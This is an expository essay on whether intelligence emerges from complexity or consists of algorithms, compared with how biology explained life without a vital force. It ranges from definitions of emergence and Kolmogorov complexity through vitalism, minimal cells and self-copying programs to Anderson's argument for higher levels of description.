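# Whether intelligence emerges from complexity, and the comparison with life

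## What is meant by emergence, complexity and algorithm

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of many parts, of properties that no part has by itself. A river, for example, has pressure and a current, which a single water molecule does not. Philosophers and scientists apply the word to tornadoes, ant colonies, living cells and minds. AI researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Some people hold that intelligence itself appears once a system becomes complex enough, as life supposedly emerged from sufficiently complex chemistry. Others answer that intelligence is a set of useful algorithms, and that "emergence" explains it no better than "vital force" explained life.

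In conversation, one person often says that a large enough neural network (a program built from many simple numerical units, whose connections change during training) will start to think, and another asks which procedure it will be running when it does. They may not disagree, since the first may be predicting what will happen and the second asking for an explanation of it. Whether they do depends on what they mean by "think", "large enough" and "procedure".

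The comparison with life does not settle which of them is right, because people draw it for different purposes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees life and intelligence as continuous. His 2025 book *What is Intelligence?*, as summarised in a Poggio Lab (MIT) interview with him, describes intelligence as a kind of prediction that runs from the first self-replicating molecules to present-day AI. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens people who think no machine could be truly intelligent to the vitalists, who thought life needed something beyond physics and chemistry.

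### Intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals and solve problems, including new ones. This wording is close to that of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who examined more than 70 definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter picked out what the definitions had in common: an agent interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails at some objective, and can adapt to different objectives and environments. They condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they rule out skill in a single environment that is fixed and known in advance, so a program that plays one game perfectly and does nothing else has little intelligence in this sense.

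Such a definition describes only what a system does and leaves open how it works inside. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, a stock market predicts prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, each in a narrow domain and by different means. Leaving the mechanism open is useful here because the dispute is about what goes on inside, and a definition that mentioned algorithms or emergence would settle it in advance.

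Not everyone accepts this neutral definition. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell describe intelligence as doing "more with less", by using a modest stock of ideas, and analogies between them, to solve a broad range of problems. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods, they note, but nobody thinks it is intelligent, because it cannot relate those methods to one another or modify them into new ones. Legg and Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". Both definitions would exclude the calculator, Legg and Hutter's because it is narrow. The two would give different answers for a machine that solved a great variety of new problems with an enormous and wasteful collection of special tricks. By the definition used here, that machine is intelligent, and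 its wastefulness is a separate fact.

Consciousness is different from the ability to solve problems. Philosophers usually call a system conscious when there is something it is like to be that system. Many people suppose that a machine could prove theorems and plan journeys without being conscious, and an animal might feel pain while being poor at solving problems. The word "think" can refer to either, so someone who says that a large network will start to think may mean that it will solve problems or that it will become conscious, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

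### Algorithms

An algorithm is a definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs step by step, whatever carries it out. One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and keep dividing each divisor by the new remainder until the remainder is zero. The last number you divided by is the answer. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. A schoolchild with a pencil, a person with a heap of pebbles and a computer chip can all run this procedure.

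If we know the algorithm, we also know why its answers are correct. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide the remainder when 48 is divided by 18, so each step keeps the common divisors and makes the numbers smaller. The same reasoning applies to pairs of numbers that nobody has tried, while a table of past answers would give no assurance about them.

Someone who asks what procedure the network follows wants a description in terms of the problem: what the network represents, what it does with those representations, and why this yields good translations. Saying that it multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order is true but doesn't explain how it translates French, because the same is true of a network with random connections that outputs gibberish. For some systems, people do have a description in terms of the problem. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also from the supplements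 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer whose programmers wrote its code by hand, so anyone can inspect a piece of it and see what it contributes. The same supplement acknowledges that we know very little about many of the algorithms at work in the brain.

### Weak and strong emergence

An emergent property is one that a whole has, that none of its parts has on its own, and that comes from how the parts interact. This definition is very broad. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) remarked in *Varieties of Emergence* that a definition asking only for properties the parts lack would count filing cabinets and decks of cards as emergent. Most of the argument concerns two narrower notions.

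The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the standard account of weak emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system with small-scale parts and a rule that governs how their states change. In his account, a large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions (including the starting state), "but only by simulation", that is, by applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result.

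His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Some starting patterns are easy to reason about. Counting neighbours shows that a two-by-two block never changes. The R pentomino, a connected group of five cells, is harder to predict. It spreads outwards, throwing off debris and small moving patterns called gliders. Running it was the only known way to find out whether it would grow for ever, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Everything it does follows from the rule, with no further input.

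Bedau insisted that even an ideal calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps of the simulation, so the need for simulation doesn't come from human limitations. He admitted that he had no proof of this for the R pentomino, only the experience that no one had found a shortcut. Other philosophers doubt that weak emergence describes anything more than the limits of our knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports this objection and tries to answer it. A looser definition is enough for the question about intelligence. In weak emergence, the whole's behaviour follows from the parts and their rules, but in practice people can find it only by working through the interactions.

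Chalmers uses the same label differently, calling a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is *unexpected* given the rules for the parts. Gliders qualify because few people reading Conway's rule would foresee them. But what is unexpected depends on the observer, and in an early note that he attached to the paper, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property". Someone who says in this sense that intelligence emerged from a network is mostly describing their own expectations rather than the network.

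Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. He still expects that a duplicate of a person's brain state would have the same experiences, but he thinks this link needs fundamental laws in addition to those of physics.

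Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complained that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, by then some 25 years old. He was criticizing a version in which the whole acts on its parts through a power that does not come from the parts. Chalmers's case does not depend on such a power, since he leaves open whether consciousness has one, so the charge applies to him less directly. His view does, however, require more basic laws.

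This matters less for intelligence than one might expect. Chalmers holds that an ideal reasoner who had all the physical facts, and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce everything else, including the facts of biology and economics. He also holds that the "cognitive" behaviour of artificial neural networks follows from their low-level workings. So even a leading defender of strong emergence does not claim it for the ability to solve problems. Anyone who does would need a separate argument, because the one about seeing red does not apply to problem-solving.

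AI researchers also use the word in other ways. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two. In one, every ability a network acquires in training is emergent, because engineers design only the network's simple structure and its training method. In the other, an ability is emergent if it arrives suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger, for example when small models fail at three-digit addition and a much bigger one mostly succeeds.

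Krakauer and colleagues think both uses miss what defines emergence. For them, emergence requires coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones that still predict what the system does. For example, an engineer can predict how water moves through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. On their account, a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Showing that an ability had emerged in a language model would instead require looking inside the network and finding the new summary variables it uses.

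### Senses of "complex"

In everyday speech, a thing is complex if it has many parts, if its parts interact a great deal, or if people find it hard to understand. Perhaps one word covers all three because they often occur together, as in a brain or a large company. But a thing can have many interacting parts without being hard to understand. A bottle of air contains far more molecules than a brain has neurons, and they collide constantly, but a few summary numbers describe most of what we want to know about it.

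Mathematicians have a stricter notion. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. (The length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, which matters little for large objects.)

A string of a million zeros has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity because one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, is just as long, but there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that prints it. Short programs are so scarce that fewer than one in a million of the possible records can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record. Yet the tosses do not interact, and there is nothing in the record to understand.

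The Mandelbrot set, by contrast, is something most people would call extremely complex, but a few lines of code can draw it. A point on the plane, treated as a complex number *c*, belongs to the set if the values stay bounded when you start from zero and repeatedly square the current value and add *c*. A picture of the set shows spirals and filaments with more of the same inside them at every magnification. *Complexity and Intelligence* observes that the right reaction in Kolmogorov's sense is "how simple". The essay adds that one particular swirl can have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the entire set, because a program for the swirl must also specify where to look.

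"Complex enough" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the kind of complexity. If it means Kolmogorov complexity, random noise scores highest. If it means "hard to understand", it describes the observer, and it is difficult to see how an observer's confusion about a machine could make the machine intelligent. The number of parts and the amount of interaction between them are better candidates.

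### Three views of intelligence

With these terms in place, the positions in the dispute come to the following.

- On the threshold view, a system becomes intelligent once it is complex enough, whatever its organisation.
- On the emergentist view, intelligence is a higher-level property of suitably organised parts and needs its own level of description.
- On the algorithmic view, intelligence consists of useful algorithms, and we explain it by saying what they are.

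The emergentist and algorithmic views can both be true. Conway proved that gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life can act as logic gates, and that enough of these gates make a universal computer, which can run any algorithm, including Euclid's. Each cell only responds to its neighbours, so it is the whole pattern that does the division in Euclid's algorithm. A list of which cells switched on and off would be a very poor explanation of that division. A good explanation is at a higher level, as the emergentist says, and at that level the pattern is running an algorithm. The computer scientist Hillis (1988) took a similar position on minds. Asked which side he was on, he replied that the emergent system he could most easily imagine would carry out symbolic thought as an emergent property.

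People who hold these two views still disagree, apparently about which algorithms matter and how they fit together. Krakauer and colleagues say that a gifted mathematician is not just a vast assemblage of calculators, and they would presumably also deny that intelligence is just a list of useful algorithms. A defender of the algorithmic view can answer that a system also draws analogies by some procedure, which belongs on the list. The two views would flatly contradict each other only if the emergentist claimed strong emergence for intelligence, since then no account of the parts and their procedures could be complete. The algorithmic view also leaves open how long the list is. LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence* raises the possibility that one simple algorithm might be enough, and acknowledges a strong common intuition that intelligence is irreducibly complex.

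The threshold view does conflict with the algorithmic one. Suppose two networks have the same number of units and the same wiring, but one has been trained and can multiply numbers it has never seen, while the other has random connection strengths. If complexity means the number of parts or connections, both networks are above the threshold or both are below it. On the algorithmic view, they differ in the respect that matters, because only one contains a procedure for multiplying. The emergentist also has to reject the threshold view as stated, because emergentism requires a system to be "suitably organised" and the threshold view applies to a system "whatever its organisation".

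It is hard to find a serious author who defends the threshold view in this pure form. The closest is probably the idea, described in the essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. Size matters a great deal in that claim, but the network also needs a method of learning and something varied to learn from. On this reading, a large network becomes intelligent because training has room to build the right procedures in it, so it is fair to ask which procedure it will be running.

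## How biology explained life without a vital force

For most of the nineteenth century, chemistry could explain almost nothing about how bodies stay alive, how wounds heal or how seeds grow into trees. Vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a force or principle beyond physics and chemistry, offered one explanation, and some very able scientists believed it.

### What vitalists claimed

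Some vitalists thought that plants and animals needed the force to make their characteristic substances, while others thought that it directed growth and repair. In the late eighteenth century, the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach cut up hydra, small freshwater animals, and saw the missing parts grow back. He inferred that living matter had a "formative drive", though he admitted that this name explained nothing by itself.

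The physicist Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics, was still defending a vital principle in his late seventies. A letter in *The Spectator* in April 1892 quoted his view that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range" of the science of his day. In 1903 he told a meeting in London that biologists were returning to a vital principle, according to the newspaper article *Life and Natural Law* (1903). In *Science Affirms Creative Power*, Kelvin (1903) argued that the only alternative to believing in creative power was the theory that atoms fall together by chance. He asked his listeners to imagine atoms forming a crystal, a sprig of moss or a microbe by chance. He then wrote to *The Times* to withdraw the example of the crystal, which he agreed could form without help.

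Kelvin was right that atoms thrown together at random would almost never make a microbe. But he left out a third possibility, natural selection, which Charles Darwin had published in 1859. Selection keeps the variants that reproduce best and builds on them, so no single step has to be very improbable. However, it needs something that already reproduces, so it did not explain the first organism.

The argument over vitalism was about living things in general, not minds in particular. In *Organism and Mechanism*, one of his Gifford Lectures of the 1910s, the naturalist J. Arthur Thomson accepted that chemical and physical laws apply to organisms but doubted that they were enough to account for development or behaviour. Elsewhere in the lectures he remarked that vitalism would be just as much of a puzzle in a world of plants where human beings were the only animals.

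The embryologist Hans Driesch had the best experimental case. In 1888 his colleague Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell had grown into half an embryo. This was what one would expect if an embryo is a machine whose parts the first division shares out between the two cells. Driesch tried sea urchins in 1891. Instead of killing a cell, he shook two-cell embryos in sea water until the cells came apart. He expected half-larvae, but each cell grew into a whole larva, smaller than usual and otherwise normal. (Roux's dead cell had stayed attached to the living one, which turned out to make the difference.)

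Driesch reasoned that no machine can be cut in two and leave two complete machines. He concluded that something other than a physical part must direct each piece of an organism according to the plan of the whole, and he called it entelechy, a term he took from Aristotle. This was a reasonable view in 1891, because the machines he knew, such as steam engines and clocks, stop working when cut in half.

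### Substances and energy

Biologists explained, one at a time, the things that people had attributed to a vital force, rather than ruling the force out with a single test.

Textbooks often date the end of vitalism to 1828, when the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, which chemists had until then obtained only from animals. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, went back to what Wöhler and his contemporaries wrote. Wöhler was combining cyanic acid with ammonia, which in theory should have produced a salt, ammonium cyanate, but he got white crystals with none of the properties of a salt. He had seen the same crystals in 1824 without identifying them, and now recognised them as urea. He wrote to his former teacher, the Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius, that he could make urea "without need of a kidney or even an animal".

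Chemists at the time were struck that two very different substances could contain the same elements in the same proportions. Berzelius congratulated Wöhler and remarked how odd it was that the salt had vanished. Nine years later, Berzelius's textbook still described a vital force lying entirely outside the inorganic elements, and its 26-page introduction to organic chemistry did not mention urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound. Wöhler himself pointed out that his cyanic acid and ammonia had come from organic material, so a vitalist could say that something organic had survived in them. Ramberg thinks Wöhler probably had vitalism in mind, since he kept calling his product "artificial", but Wöhler never drew a conclusion about vitalism in print.

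Ramberg traces the familiar story to a history of chemistry that Hermann Kopp published in the 1840s and to Hermann Kolbe's textbook of 1854. Both wrote that Wöhler had broken down the barrier between organic and inorganic compounds, and later writers added that he had disproved the vital force. The career of Justus Liebig, another leading chemist, suggests that making organic compounds had little to do with rejecting the vital force. In 1837 Liebig publicly praised the making of urea "without the assistance of the vital functions" as the start of a new era. But in a recollection reproduced by Today in Science History, Kelvin said he asked Liebig some 25 years later whether grass and flowers grew by mere chemical force. Liebig answered that he could no more believe that than believe a book of botany grew that way.

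Liebig could consistently accept Wöhler's synthesis of urea and still believe in a vital force. The synthesis was evidence against the claim that only a vital force can make organic substances, and chemists strengthened that evidence by making many other organic substances. But it did not explain how a plant makes the right substances in the right places, so vitalists could still attribute that ability to a vital force.

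Vitalists could also suppose that the force supplied energy. Max Rubner, a German physiologist, tested this in the early 1890s by keeping dogs in a chamber that measured the heat they gave off. He compared this with the heat they should have produced from the food they broke down, which he calculated from the heat the same food gives off when burnt, minus the energy left in their urine and faeces. Over the whole series, the two figures agreed to within about one per cent. Any energy a vital force added was too little for Rubner to detect. His result did not rule out a force that steers matter without adding energy, which is how Driesch described entelechy.

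Fermentation was a harder case, because Louis Pasteur had concluded from experiments that only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand, squeezed the paste in a hydraulic press and filtered the juice, leaving no living cells in it. When he added sugar, the juice still turned it into alcohol and carbon dioxide.

Buchner credited fermentation to a single substance, which he called zymase. About forty years later, biochemists had found that "zymase" was a dozen or so enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions), each working on the product of the one before, and could write out the conversion of sugar to alcohol step by step. Buchner's experiment did not show where the enzymes come from, since the juice fermented sugar but did not make more yeast.

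### Heredity and development

Reproduction looked like the most distinctive thing living bodies do. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, drawing on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and others, proposed the structure of DNA. The molecule has two strands, each a long sequence of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. A on one strand always pairs with T on the other, and G with C, so either strand determines the other. To copy the molecule, a cell separates the strands and builds a new matching strand on each.

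In 1958, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested how DNA is copied. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until all the bacterial DNA was heavy, then moved the bacteria to ordinary nitrogen. After one round of copying, all the DNA had an intermediate density. After two rounds, half was intermediate and half was light, as expected if every new molecule keeps one old strand and gains one new one.

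Heredity depends on a copying procedure simple enough for a schoolchild to carry out on paper. But enzymes do the copying, and the cell builds those enzymes from instructions in the DNA, so copying still requires an existing cell. The structure of DNA also didn't explain how cells with the same DNA become skin, gut and nerve.

François Jacob and Jacques Monod supplied the main idea in 1961, from work on the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium has genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, but mostly leaves them unused when lactose is absent. A protein sits on the DNA beside these genes and blocks the machinery that reads them. When lactose arrives, the cell turns a little of it into a related sugar, which binds to the blocking protein and releases it from the DNA. The DNA therefore contains conditional instructions as well as recipes for proteins. In animals, the product of one gene often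 switches other genes on or off, and cells send one another molecules that do the same.

Gene regulation and the layout of the egg explain the sea urchin results that Driesch attributed to entelechy. Every cell of an early sea urchin embryo has a complete copy of the DNA, and what the cell becomes depends on the materials it inherited from the egg and on signals from its neighbours. The first two divisions cut the egg from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets material from both ends. A cell separated at this stage has everything that a fertilised egg has, in smaller amounts, and no signals from neighbours to limit what it becomes, so it can develop into a whole larva. The third division cuts across the middle. In the 1930s the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated embryos along that line and found that the top half became little more than a hollow ball. Entelechy doesn't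 explain why the first separation is harmless and the second is not.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad found the weak point in Driesch's argument long before biologists knew what DNA does. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), he pointed out that the smallest piece anyone can cut from an embryo may still contain an enormous number of similar, very complex microscopic structures. Driesch's machine could still work after being divided if every part carried the full instructions.

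By 2012 Eric Davidson's group at the California Institute of Technology could write down many of those instructions for the sea urchin, the animal Driesch had studied. They turned the known switches among about 50 genes into logical rules and used a computer to calculate where and when each gene would be active during roughly the first 30 hours of development. The results largely matched what they saw in embryos. The rules covered only part of the embryo and only its early life, and biologists still study the separate problem of how a half-sized embryo keeps its proportions.

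### The middle position of Mill and Broad

Some people who rejected the vital force still doubted that chemistry could explain life. John Stuart Mill first set out this idea systematically in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). The chapter begins with mechanics, where the joint effect of several forces is the sum of their separate effects. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Chemical combination does not follow this rule, since water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Mill thought that living bodies depart from it even further. A tongue consists of gelatine and similar substances, but he thought no amount of knowledge about gelatine would let us predict that a tongue can taste.

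Mill still expected the complicated facts of life to follow from a few fairly simple laws of life, even though those laws would "never be deducible from the mere laws of the ingredients". He also stressed that living bodies still obey the laws of their ingredients as well as the new ones, and that they weigh exactly as much as their parts. He was even more hopeful about chemistry, and thought someone might one day find laws for predicting a compound's properties before it was made.

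Broad stated the position most precisely. He thought the quarrel between mechanists and vitalists had gone badly because both names covered several theories, and he distinguished three.

- Substantial vitalism holds that living things contain a special component, such as Driesch's entelechy, which dead things lack.
- Emergent vitalism holds that there is no special component, and that the behaviour of a living body depends entirely on its parts and their arrangement, but that nobody could deduce this behaviour, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave separately or in non-living things.
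- Biological mechanism holds that someone with enough knowledge of that kind could deduce it.

Broad thought little of the first view, that living things contain an entelechy. He granted that it has the same form as a respectable chemical explanation, since chemists say that silver chloride differs from common salt because it contains silver. But chemists can isolate silver, and they can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change. Nobody can isolate an entelechy, or move one from a living man into a corpse and watch the man die and the corpse revive. Broad suspected that many people had accepted entelechies only because they disliked mechanism and hadn't noticed that emergent vitalism was an alternative.

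He imagined a "mathematical archangel" to distinguish the other two theories. It can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If mechanism is true, the archangel could work out how a living body behaves without having observed one, just as a person who knows mechanics can predict what a clock will do from a description of its parts. If emergent vitalism is true, the archangel would have to study living bodies themselves. Emergent vitalism is strong emergence, in the sense used earlier, applied to life.

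Broad supported it mainly by an analogy with chemistry, and did not claim to have proved it. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study the compound itself. If two elements could combine into something so unpredictable, a living body might also be unpredictable from its chemicals.

The analogy soon became evidence against his view. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms bind together, and chemists can now compute many properties of small molecules that nobody has made. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), concluded that scientific advances of this kind brought the movement down. He thought its theory was coherent and free of philosophical mistakes, but factually wrong.

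Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this historical account. They found no contemporary who treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and many who thought it helped. Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum mechanics, said in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute emergentism's decline to philosophical criticism. Critics argued that something cannot both depend wholly on its parts and be independent of them. They also complained that emergentists gave no reason to believe in emergence and told people to accept it without explanation. The philosopher Samuel Alexander, for example, recommended "natural piety" towards it.

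Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case for why philosophers lost interest, but they deliberately leave aside McLaughlin's other claim, that emergentism about life is false. The evidence for that claim does not depend on what anyone thought in the 1930s. Under emergent vitalism, chemicals may follow different laws inside a living body than outside it. But Buchner's enzymes fermented sugar in a juice with no living cells, and in the 1950s Arthur Kornberg's laboratory copied DNA in a test tube with an enzyme taken from bacteria. Nobody has deduced a whole bacterium from physics, so the case for mechanism is still inductive. It rests on the many functions that biologists have explained without finding a chemical law that holds only in living things.

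Another of Broad's examples has lasted better. He argued that even if mechanism is true, the archangel could predict the structure of ammonia and its effect on the lining of the nose, but not what ammonia smells like. This argument, much like Chalmers's about seeing red, is about conscious experience and does not support vitalism about growth or reproduction.

### Minimal cells

Biologists still call life emergent, but usually in the weak sense. A bacterium is alive because of how its molecules interact, although none of those molecules is itself alive. In practice, the only way to find out what so many interactions produce together is to work through them or watch them happen. Some biologists have tried to find out how few parts a living thing needs.

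In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built the whole genome of a small bacterium, about a million bases long, from chemically synthesised DNA. They put it into a cell of a related species, and the cell's descendants belonged to the species whose genome they carried. The team then tried to design a much smaller genome from what biologists knew about the genes, but the design failed to produce a living cell. So they disrupted genes to see which the cell could do without. In 2016 they announced a cell, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. It grew in the laboratory and doubled about every three hours.

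The team did not know what 149 of the 473 genes did. That is nearly a third of the smallest set of genes known to keep a cell growing in the laboratory. For some of the 149, they knew the general type of protein, such as one that moves something across the cell's membrane, but not what it moved. They had no idea what the others did.

The cells also divided into odd shapes and sizes. Adding back 19 genes produced a sturdier version, JCVI-syn3A, with 493 genes and a doubling time of under two hours. In 2021 researchers reported that normal division required seven of the 19 together, and nobody knew exactly what five of those seven did. Biologists have since assigned functions to many of the unknown genes, but the functions of dozens are still unclear.

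These gaps concern what identified pieces of ordinary DNA do. Researchers can delete these pieces, put them back and trace them to particular proteins, but do not yet know their function. A vitalist could find some comfort in that, but in Driesch's case people had no idea what kind of thing could do the job.

In 2025 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues at the University of Illinois described a three-dimensional computer simulation of JCVI-syn3A's whole life cycle, from one cell to two. It tracks how the cell runs its metabolism, reads its genes, copies its DNA and grows its membrane. The simulated cells took about as long to double as real ones, and runs differed slightly because molecules meet by chance. The simulation is close to a working example of weak emergence, but it falls short of what Broad's archangel could do because the researchers took many reaction rates from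 experiments and used microscope images to guide how the cell changes shape.

The minimal cell also started from life, because researchers put its synthetic genome into a cell that already had a membrane and the machinery for reading genes. Answering Kelvin's question about how the first living thing could arise from atoms requires a different kind of experiment.

### Self-copying programs from random code

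Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, looked for the start of reproduction in a computer. They began with random code and gave it no goal. Earlier researchers had mostly written a self-copying program by hand and studied how it evolved, as Thomas Ray did in a system called Tierra. One exception was John Koza, who found self-copying programs by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

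The experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In the main language used, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and start or end a loop. In each round, called an epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program of 128 bytes, split it in the middle and returned the halves to the soup. Programs and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite its partner or itself. The experiment did not reward programs for any particular behavior.

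For a while, the programs did little but overwrite each other haphazardly. Then, in some runs, a program appeared that copied itself over whatever partner it met, and its copies soon filled the soup. The researchers detected this by compressing the soup's contents. Random bytes hardly compress, but a soup full of copies compresses very well, so the soup's Kolmogorov complexity dropped sharply when this lifelike copying began.

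The replicator that arose was an algorithm, and the researchers could read it. In one example, a short loop moves the writing pointer one place, copies a byte, moves the reading pointer one place and goes back to the start. The loop writes the copy backwards, but the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy is correct. The loop copies the program although no single instruction does, and it is both an emergent property of the instructions and a definite procedure.

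Of 1,000 runs with the same settings, 40 per cent made the change within 16,000 epochs. To check whether self-copiers had been there from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that only three had changed. A single hand-written self-copier planted in the soup took over within 128 epochs 22 per cent of the time, so if most soups had started with a self-copier, far more than three runs would have changed. When the researchers switched off random mutation, which had been altering 0.024 per cent of bytes, about half of the runs still changed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, rather than through lucky starting strings or mutations.

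Members of the same team have since revised part of that conclusion. In 2024 they could detect a self-copier only after it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for single programs. It runs a program beside random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside fresh random bytes, and repeats this for five generations in several separate lineages. The program counts as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably. This test let them compare the soup with plain guessing, in a slightly different version of the language.

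| How the programs were produced | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Running random pairs together, as in the soup | 5 million |
| Guessing, with every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Guessing, with bytes in the proportions that the soup itself writes | 1.7 million |
| Guessing, with about half of the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

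The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart, as copying requires. The soup does about six times better than completely blind guessing but worse than guessing with a sensible mixture of bytes, though the researchers chose the best mixtures knowing which bytes were instructions. Knierim and colleagues also tried cancelling any interaction that joined pieces of code into combinations beyond a set depth. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. In this system, then, a self-copier can appear without programs interacting and without being built up from simpler working parts, but programs must interact for it to spread.

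How soon a self-copier appears seems to depend a good deal on how short it can be. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of the language Forth in which one byte can copy itself, and almost every soup changed within 1,000 epochs. They also tried SUBLEQ, which can run any algorithm using a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and then jumps or continues depending on the result. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in a modified version of the language. When they planted a self-copier in either version, its copies often took over the soup. Without a planted self-copier, both soups were still almost uniformly random after billions of executions. Chemistry has no ready-made copying instruction either, and nobody knows how short the shortest self-copying molecule could be.

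## How intelligence could emerge from many simple parts

Most people who say that intelligence emerges accept that brains and computers obey ordinary physics. But they hold that a complete account of the parts would still leave out what we want to understand, because concepts such as memory and recognition apply only to the whole. The best-known argument for this kind of view comes from the physics of solids and molecules.

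### Anderson's argument for higher levels

In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson, who worked on the physics of solids at Bell Labs, objected to the idea that only particle physicists do fundamental research. He fully accepted reductionism, by which he meant that everything, including our minds, obeys the same basic laws. But he denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He arranged the sciences in a ladder running up from particle physics through chemistry and biology to psychology and the social sciences. What each science studies obeys the laws of the science below it. But he wrote that "psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry," because finding the laws and concepts of each science takes just as much creativity as it did for the one below.

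Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. The relevant laws of physics are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. Ammonia keeps this symmetry because its nitrogen moves back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but heavier atoms, and nobody had seen it invert, though in theory it must do so eventually. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Chemists therefore have to describe a sugar molecule as left-handed or right-handed, although the laws are the same for both. Anderson called this broken symmetry. Describing the larger molecule requires the concept of handedness, but no new basic law.

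Some very cold metals can carry current without resistance, which is called superconductivity. Physicists knew every basic law they needed to explain it about 30 years before anyone did. They didn't yet understand what the electrons in such a metal do together. An emergentist can argue that neuroscience is in a similar position, because neuroscientists understand single neurons well but understand poorly how billions of them produce a thought.

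The memoir *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025) points out that Anderson's essay "More Is Different" never uses the word "emergence". Some writers cite the essay in support of strong emergence, but *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) argues that they overlook Anderson's reductionism and that his position is weak emergence. That seems right, because Anderson thought that building up from the laws was nearly impossible in practice but never suggested that the laws left anything undetermined.

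*More Really is Different* (2008) argues for a stronger conclusion using the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. The paper proves that for an infinite grid, many large-scale properties are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can calculate them in every case from the interactions between the magnets. The proof makes the magnets act as a computer, and no procedure can predict what every possible computer program will do. But real magnets and brains are finite, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

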